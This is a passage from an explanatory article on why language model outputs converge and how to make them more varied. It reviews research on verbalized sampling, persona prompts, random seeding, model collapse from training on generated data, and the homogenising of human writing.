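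Together, these results strongly support asking for several answers at once. Also asking for each answer's probability seems worth trying for stories and poems, but is less useful for short answers.

### Will two users still get the same answer?

These gains do not guarantee that separate users will get different results. Suppose everyone who sends the same prompt receives the same five stories. If they all use the first, they will all publish the same story. If each picks at random, any two users will choose the same story 20% of the time. Thirty answers picked this way would look quite varied by average similarity, even though they included only five different stories.

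Choosing one option at random according to the model's stated probabilities can bring back some of the repetition. If the model gives its five options probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10%, 5% and 5%, two users who choose from that list this way will get the same option about 52% of the time. In the creative writing tests, Zhang and colleagues kept all the answers instead of choosing among them by probability. Asking only for options below a certain probability avoids the most obvious ones, and in tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower limits produced more diversity.

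### Quality and computing costs

Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge quality. Prompts for a plain list and the standard verbalized sampling prompt both lowered it somewhat, and more so in smaller models. Quality improved in the larger models with two more complex versions of verbalized sampling, in which the model reasoned first or produced its answers over several rounds. The larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as the smaller ones. Asking for too many answers in one call lowered the quality of the answers.

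The extra variety did not necessarily make answers less accurate. On 40 questions such as "Name a US state", the method produced more of the valid answers, and nearly all of its answers were still correct.

Variety also made training data more useful. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 mathematics questions with each method, then fine-tuned smaller models on them. The smaller models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests before fine-tuning. Their average fell to 30.6% after training on questions written one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling.

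The most certain drawback of asking for several answers is the extra computation. Five full answers take about five times as much text as one, and someone who needs a single page will discard four of them. Asking for one-sentence descriptions first, then building only the chosen page, avoids most of the extra computation.

Prompts recover only part of the diversity that post-training removes. With verbalized sampling, the diversity of poems by the fully trained Tülu 3 model was about 30%, nearly three times the level with ordinary prompts but only two-thirds of the base model's level.

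### Personas and requests for originality

People often ask a model to be more original. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five such additions to the prompt "Write a metaphor about" a topic, using the same 15 models and 12 topics as in their earlier analysis. The first asked for a "creative" metaphor, the second for one that avoided clichés, and the third for one inspired by an unexpected domain. The fourth told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and the fifth told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something different.

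All five prompts made the embeddings more varied, and the poet persona had the largest effect. The researchers calculated the effective number of independent directions in which the answers varied, which is closely related to the Vendi score. This number rose from 17.4 to 28.9 for a single model and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all the models together. Longer answers do not explain the increase, since the prompt with the largest gain produced the shortest ones.

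The ideas changed much less than the embeddings. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet persona and to 3.97 with the instruction to avoid the usual metaphor, but neither increase was distinguishable from chance. But under the strongest prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to 34–35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

The share of unclassified answers also rose, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of these may contain new ideas that the count missed, while others may be too muddled to express a clear idea. The researchers did not measure quality, so the proportion of each is unknown. The experiment does show that prompts can make answers more varied, contrary to the view that only changes in training will help.

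In an older study, *Growing a Tail* (2024), Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem and colleagues measured variety by counting different answers. They asked models ten times for three influential people from the nineteenth century or three cities worth visiting, and in some runs added "Answer from diverse perspectives" after the question. The table shows the average number of different names among roughly 30, for six models from 2023 and 2024.

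| Source of the answers | People from the nineteenth century | Cities |
|---|---|---|
| Models at temperature 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Temperature 0.3, with the added sentence | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Temperature 1 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| Temperature 1, with the added sentence | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Ten people on X | 25 | 27 |

At a temperature of 1, which is closer to ordinary use, the extra sentence led the models to name 71% more different people and 39% more different cities. The models still gave only about half as many different names as humans did.

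That gap probably exaggerates the difference, since the comparison is again between one model and many people. The human answers also came from public threads, where people can read earlier replies and may avoid repeating them.

Combining several models helped only when the researchers also used the other methods. At the low temperature, 180 answers from the six models contained 10 different historical figures, compared with 37 when they raised the temperature and added the sentence.

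Prompts that produced more names did not always produce more cultural variety. Nearly all the television series the models recommended were in English, whatever the prompt, but the share of women among the historical figures rose from 17% to 30%. Shur-Ofry and colleagues found no substantial increase in errors.

### Bringing in material from outside

If a thousand bakeries all ask for a page by a startling poet, they are still sending the same prompt. Adding details about each bakery avoids this problem, and a program can get a similar effect by adding a few random words to each request. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes one such method, String Seed of Thought, which uses random strings to add variety.

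Even rewording a question can make the answers much more varied. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, four small models answered five open-ended survey questions 200 times each. Varying the wording between calls raised the entropy of the answers by an average of 0.98 nats, which multiplies the effective number of answers by about 2.7. Changing only features such as spacing and punctuation had almost no effect (0.01 nats). Real users rarely phrase a request identically, so experiments that repeat one prompt may overstate how similar users' results are.

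The added variation can also be realistic. In the opinion surveys, varying the wording and the order of the options from one simulated person to the next reduced the error from 46% to 36%. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also became closer to the real ones, which would not happen if the variation were random noise.

*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing the languages in which a model reasons raises the limit on how diverse its outputs can be and broadens the cultural knowledge and values they cover.

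Another approach is to let software propose options at random and have the model decide which to keep. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, tried this with weighted coin flips, using a standard statistical method called rejection sampling. If $P(x)$ is the desired probability of an outcome and $Q(x)$ is the probability that the software proposes it, the model should accept it with probability

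$$A(x) = \frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)}, \qquad M = \max_x \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose the goal is 70% heads and the software proposes heads and tails equally often. Then $M$ is 1.4, and the model should accept every head and 43% of the tails. Of every 100 proposals, it would accept about 50 heads and 21 tails, which is about 70% heads.

The prompt omits this formula. It describes the two distributions and the proposed outcome, and the model must decide whether to accept that outcome. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the average gap between the intended and actual share of one outcome fell from about 20 percentage points to 6. Better wording alone was less reliable. In the best case, stating the probabilities of both outcomes instead of one roughly halved the Llama model's error, but the most effective wording differed between models. Longer reasoning did not consistently help.

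A similar division of work might suit web design. Software could pick a layout and a colour family at random, and the model could reject combinations that would not suit a bakery's site. The coin-flip results do not show how well this would work, because web design has far more than two possible outcomes.

### Planning before writing

In an early test of planning, *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024), GPT-4 was asked for new products for college students that would cost less than $50. With most prompts, its ideas were clearly less varied than those from groups of people. The most successful prompt told GPT-4 to list short titles first, then revise them to make them bolder and more different, and only then write the descriptions. The resulting ideas were almost as varied as people's.

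Later work supports planning but suggests reasoning alone is not enough. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the version of verbalized sampling that has the model reason before answering produced the most varied poems and kept quality high. But step-by-step reasoning did little to help models that had to give one random answer per call. A plan probably helps because it lists many options for the model to compare.

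A plan for a web page can describe each direction in a single line, so listing 20 directions adds little text. If every user then asks the model to build the best one, it may often choose the most conventional. Picking a direction by rolling a die avoids this, though the user may have to reject one that does not suit the business.

### Ruling out the usual choices

Telling a model to avoid its most common answer is simple, but another answer can become the new default. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls. When told to exclude 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls, which is less concentrated but still far from random.

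Web design seems to have the same problem, since Claude's defaults changed from purple gradients to cream backgrounds. A fixed list of things to avoid will therefore go out of date. The number test is better controlled because it measured the same model with and without the ban.

Finding the model's usual answers to each request first may work better. In *Seeing the Hivemind*, Khan and Wester (2026) built a writing tool that samples 12 answers to the user's prompt, maps where they cluster and collects the phrases they share. It then makes those phrases less likely and lowers the scores of words that a smaller model is likely to produce. A slider controls how far the new text moves from the usual answers.

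The tool increased semantic diversity by 85% to 167% and reduced shared phrases by 43% to 95%, but stronger settings made answers less relevant to the prompt and, beyond a certain point, added no more originality. Without safeguards against unlikely words, the text became incoherent. In a small study of 16 people, 68.8% were willing to use the strong version for several kinds of task, compared with 18.8% for the ordinary outputs.

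The tool changes token probabilities directly, so it needs an open-weight model. Users of other models can imitate part of what it does by asking for a dozen short descriptions, noting which features recur, and asking the model to avoid them in the final request. This method adapts to each brief, but it takes more effort, and the model may still produce another default.

### Asking for the right kind of difference

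General requests for variety can produce wrong answers when a question has only one correct answer. Jain and colleagues compared such requests with prompts that name the kind of difference a task needs. They sampled five responses to each of 344 prompts from five models. For factual questions with one correct answer, the general prompts produced about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. With the task-specific prompts, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently gave a single answer.

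General prompts failed in the opposite way on mathematics problems, where they did not produce different solution methods. When the prompt stated that the answer was fixed but the method could vary, the models produced two or three methods among five responses. The task-specific prompt for creative writing was to vary tone, genre, point of view, theme and structure. On open-ended tasks like this, task-specific prompts increased meaningful variety in all five models.

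Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers measured it, because the language models that judged the responses used the same definitions of a meaningful difference as the prompts did. Human ratings agreed closely with those judgments in a separate test, so the measurement method is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

How much quality appeared to fall also depended on the measure. When a general reward model scored quality and a count of different words measured variety, more variety came with clearly lower quality. With a checklist written for each prompt and a task-specific measure of variety, the loss was very small for GPT-4o. A reward model may have the same bias toward familiar text that helped narrow the outputs, and would then give unusual but good answers lower scores.

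The method first asks a model to identify the type of task, and errors at this step can lead to the wrong kind of variety. The commercial models chose the right type about 85% of the time and the open-weight ones about half the time, which may explain why the open-weight models lost more quality. Someone who writes the prompt by hand can skip this step. A bakery owner could ask for five pages with different layouts and moods but the same address, prices and opening hours.

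## What happens when outputs are fed back into models?

Feeding outputs back into models can make later outputs even more alike. A program can use each output as the next prompt, a developer can train a new model on outputs, or people can adopt a model's wording and publish it where later models will learn from it. Experiments have found less variety in all three cases. Outside experiments, researchers have found generated pictures in training sets and less variation in human writing since ChatGPT's release. There is no direct evidence that generated material from the web has made a released model's outputs less varied.

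### From picture to caption and back

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from a prompt, then LLaVA, a model that describes images, wrote a caption of up to 50 words, which became the next prompt. Neither model had any further training. The researchers chose 100 very different starting prompts and ran each at seven caption temperatures, giving 700 runs of 100 steps each.

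One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. Across all the runs, the final captions fell into 12 groups, including lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, cities at night and palatial interiors.

The count of 12 groups is approximate. The same clustering method found 14 to 20 groups at individual temperatures, even though the combined captions should contain at least as many groups as any subset. Some groups are broad, such as natural landscapes and animals. The pictures are clearer evidence, since a bridge, a lone tree and a room with three tall windows kept appearing in response to unrelated prompts.

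Higher temperatures made successive captions differ more (an average embedding distance of about 0.22 instead of 0.13) but did not stop the drift. A slight bias at each step is enough to cause drift. Suppose every run starts with a distinctive scene, and at each step 5% of distinctive scenes turn generic and 0.5% of generic scenes turn back. About 62% of the scenes will then be generic after 20 steps and 91% after 100. In longer runs of up to 1,000 steps, the pictures sometimes switched suddenly from one generic scene to another, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*.

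The captions seem to matter more than the pictures. When Hintze and colleagues combined four captioning models with four image generators, the choice of captioning model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the captions changed at each step, while the choice of generator explained only 0.2%. The instructions asked for "vivid, artistic terms", which may have favoured dramatic scenes, and the word limit forced the model to leave out details. Hintze mainly blames biases in the training pictures, which is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the training data.

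Similar loops could arise when one model designs a page and another criticises it without human supervision. *Recursive InPainting (RIP)* (2024) also argues that models are likely to process pictures from the internet repeatedly, for example to make variations of them. But the evidence of convergence so far comes from experiments, and a person who compares each version with the original request could stop the drift.

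### How a rare style disappears

When outputs become training data, a style can disappear by chance. Suppose 1% of web pages look hand-drawn and a model reproduces that share exactly. A developer then trains the next model on 100 of the first model's pages. The chance that none of them looks hand-drawn is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model cannot learn the style from this data, and neither can any later model trained only on its outputs.

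For a style with share $q$ in a sample of $M$ outputs, the chance of losing it in one generation is

$$(1-q)^M \approx e^{-qM}$$

The risk depends on $qM$, the expected number of examples. A style with one expected example has about a 37% chance of disappearing, even if the sample contains a billion pages. With ten expected examples, the chance is less than one in 20,000.

Common styles last much longer than rare ones. If each model copies the proportions in its sample exactly, the chance that two outputs differ falls by a fraction $1/M$ per generation, on average. That chance takes about 69 generations to halve when $M$ is 100 pages, and about 690,000 when $M$ is a million. Limited samples therefore put rare styles at risk first, and are unlikely to explain a rapid loss of common styles from a large dataset.

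Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought this problem to wide attention as "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In early collapse, a model loses rare cases. In late collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less. The paper proves that a model that copies its samples perfectly will eventually produce a single output if each generation learns only from a finite sample of the previous one's outputs.

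The researchers also trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text produced by the previous one. Later generations predicted real articles less well. They produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some strange text that it would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

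Beam search, as well as chance, contributed to the narrowing in this experiment. The models used it to generate text by looking for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so each generation's training data was already skewed towards likely text.

### Does keeping the original data help?

Developers rarely discard all their old data when they train a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models, starting with a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After each generation, they either replaced the data with the new model's outputs or added the outputs to it. Errors on unseen stories from the original collection rose over the generations when outputs replaced the data, but not when the researchers kept the earlier data.

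They explain the difference with a simplified model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If $E_1$ is the first generation's error, the error in generation $n$ is

$$E_n^{\text{replace}} = nE_1, \qquad E_n^{\text{add}} \le E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}E_1$$

After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original if new data replace the old, and less than 1.65 times the original if new data are added to the old. When data are added, the newest batch makes up only $1/i$ of the collection at generation $i$, and its noise adds error in proportion to the square of that share.

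A low error does not guarantee varied outputs, but a similar result applies to their spread. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites a formula for data that follow a bell curve. If each generation adds 100 new examples and keeps the old ones, the expected variance never falls below about 98% of its original value. If the new examples replace the old ones, the expected variance shrinks to zero.

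Rare features can disappear even when the original data is kept. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained an older type of image generator on celebrity portraits, keeping the original data preserved broad differences such as gender. But the generated faces became less varied and no longer seemed to include details such as glasses and accessories.

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, including rising error, shrinking variance and the loss of rare cases. They argue that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all earlier data, but that the risk of losing rare cases is real. The portrait experiment supports this distinction.

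Some theoretical results are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The proof concerns accuracy, so it does not show that such a small amount would make outputs noticeably more alike. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, and that a small, fixed share is not enough.

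### Choosing the best outputs

People usually publish the outputs they like best. Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each prompt, and users choose which to enlarge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach et al., 2024) shows that training on such choices has much the same effect as preference optimisation. If people choose from a large number of pictures each time, the result after $t$ rounds is the same as the best model under a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 1/t$, so the penalty for departing from the original model weakens with each round.

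Suppose half of a generator's pictures are centred, and people shown one centred and one off-centre picture are twice as likely to choose the centred one. The odds of a centred picture double in each generation, so centred pictures make up 97% of the output after five. Mixing original pictures into the data each time limits the effect. The table shows the share at which centred pictures settle if half of the originals are centred.

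| Original pictures in each generation's data | Centred pictures in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 100% | 50% |

Real data therefore prevent complete collapse in this example but do not restore the original balance. The shift in each round is smaller when there are only four pictures to choose from.

Qiao and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion, even though they keep all the original data. In their model, each generation adds only the outputs closest to some target. They prove that the variance shrinks to zero, quickly at first and then more slowly. Their result differs because the original data become an ever smaller share of the collection. If every generation adds as many examples as there were originally, the original data make up 10% after nine generations and 1% after 99. The proof assumes bell-shaped data and a single target, so selecting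 outputs to suit varied tastes might preserve more variety.

Synthetic data may also be selected for how well it matches real data, rather than for taste. Qiao and colleagues focus mainly on institutions such as hospitals, which may check synthetic records against their own patients' records. A hospital with few young patients could reject realistic records of young people because those records look unusual. In the researchers' experiments, checking against a reference that several institutions built together without sharing raw data reduced the loss of diversity.

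Some image datasets already contain selected outputs. Ferbach and colleagues note that the JourneyDB dataset consists of pictures that Midjourney users chose to enlarge. LAION-Aesthetics, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on, contains generated pictures selected by a model trained on human ratings. The loop therefore exists outside experiments, but these examples don't show how much it has narrowed any generator's outputs.

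### Models that learn from one another

AI-generated text on the web comes from many models, so a new model is likely to be trained on its competitors' outputs as well as its predecessors'. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, cite an estimate that AI wrote up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora. They trained three copies of a small language model for 15 generations. Each copy was trained on its own set of science or mathematics questions and, in some versions of the experiment, also on the three models' pooled outputs.

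Without pooled outputs, one model had a loss of about 3 on questions from another model's speciality, while the specialist had a loss of about 2. When pooled outputs made up half the data, the first model's loss also fell to about 2. The models became more alike in ability, mostly because they got better at each other's tasks. Two models can have the same loss and still write different answers, so the experiment does not show that their answers became more alike.

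Using several models can also slow the decline. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, then retrained each group on its pooled outputs for ten rounds. The single model was best at predicting real articles at first but deteriorated quickly. Four models did best on average over the ten rounds. Several models still had a long-term advantage when the researchers added 10% real data in each round or sampled at different temperatures.

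Part of this advantage may come from each of the 16 models training on only a sixteenth of the text in every round, which gave it less opportunity to drift. The study also measured how well the models predicted real text, not how varied their own writing was.

Whether a model collapses also depends on where the outputs come from. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can avoid collapse even when it learns only from another model's outputs, as long as the other model learns from stable sources. But a model can collapse if unstable data reach it through a chain of other models.

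### When people adopt a model's wording

Models also influence text that people publish under their own names. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, a study of more than 880,000 texts, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts written before ChatGPT's release. They report that polishing reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21–50%, except when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, which increased it.

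The rewritten texts kept most of their meaning, with 87% scoring above 0.95 in embedding similarity to their originals. This experiment therefore shows that style converged, not ideas. The new style was also not neutral, since software that guessed authors' traits from their writing more often labelled them as older, male and Democratic after the rewrite.

The researchers also studied published writing and found that variance in complexity declined in Reddit stories, computer science abstracts and local news articles after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In the abstracts, the variance was already falling before the release, but it fell faster afterward. Months with more AI-written text tended to precede lower variance in the abstracts and Reddit stories, but the news articles showed no clear link.

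This is evidence of a change outside the laboratory, but the evidence for its cause is only suggestive. The Reddit result is particularly uncertain because the analysis allowed for delays of up to 20 months and had only 83 months of data. Changes in who posts and what they write about could also affect the trend.

Experiments that compare people working with and without AI support the idea that AI use makes creative work more similar. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combines 61 results from 19 studies of creative work. A shorter conference paper on the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average increase in similarity of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow bell curves, a random score from the AI-assisted group would be higher than one from the unassisted group about 59% of the time.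 The effect is small, but it could add up when millions of people use the same few assistants.

The effect was stronger when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than when they listed creative uses for a paperclip. Ideas may also converge while wording becomes more varied, as in the stories by Olmo 3's reasoning version. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* that this is happening in human writing, and they tested the idea on personal statements by 372,793 college applicants.

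Some of the influence may last after people stop using AI. In *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, Dolan (2026) reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer found signs of convergence in later tasks that people did without AI, although only a few studies had tested this. If the effect is real, removing AI-written text from training data would not be enough to prevent the loop, because people would have written some of the more uniform text themselves.
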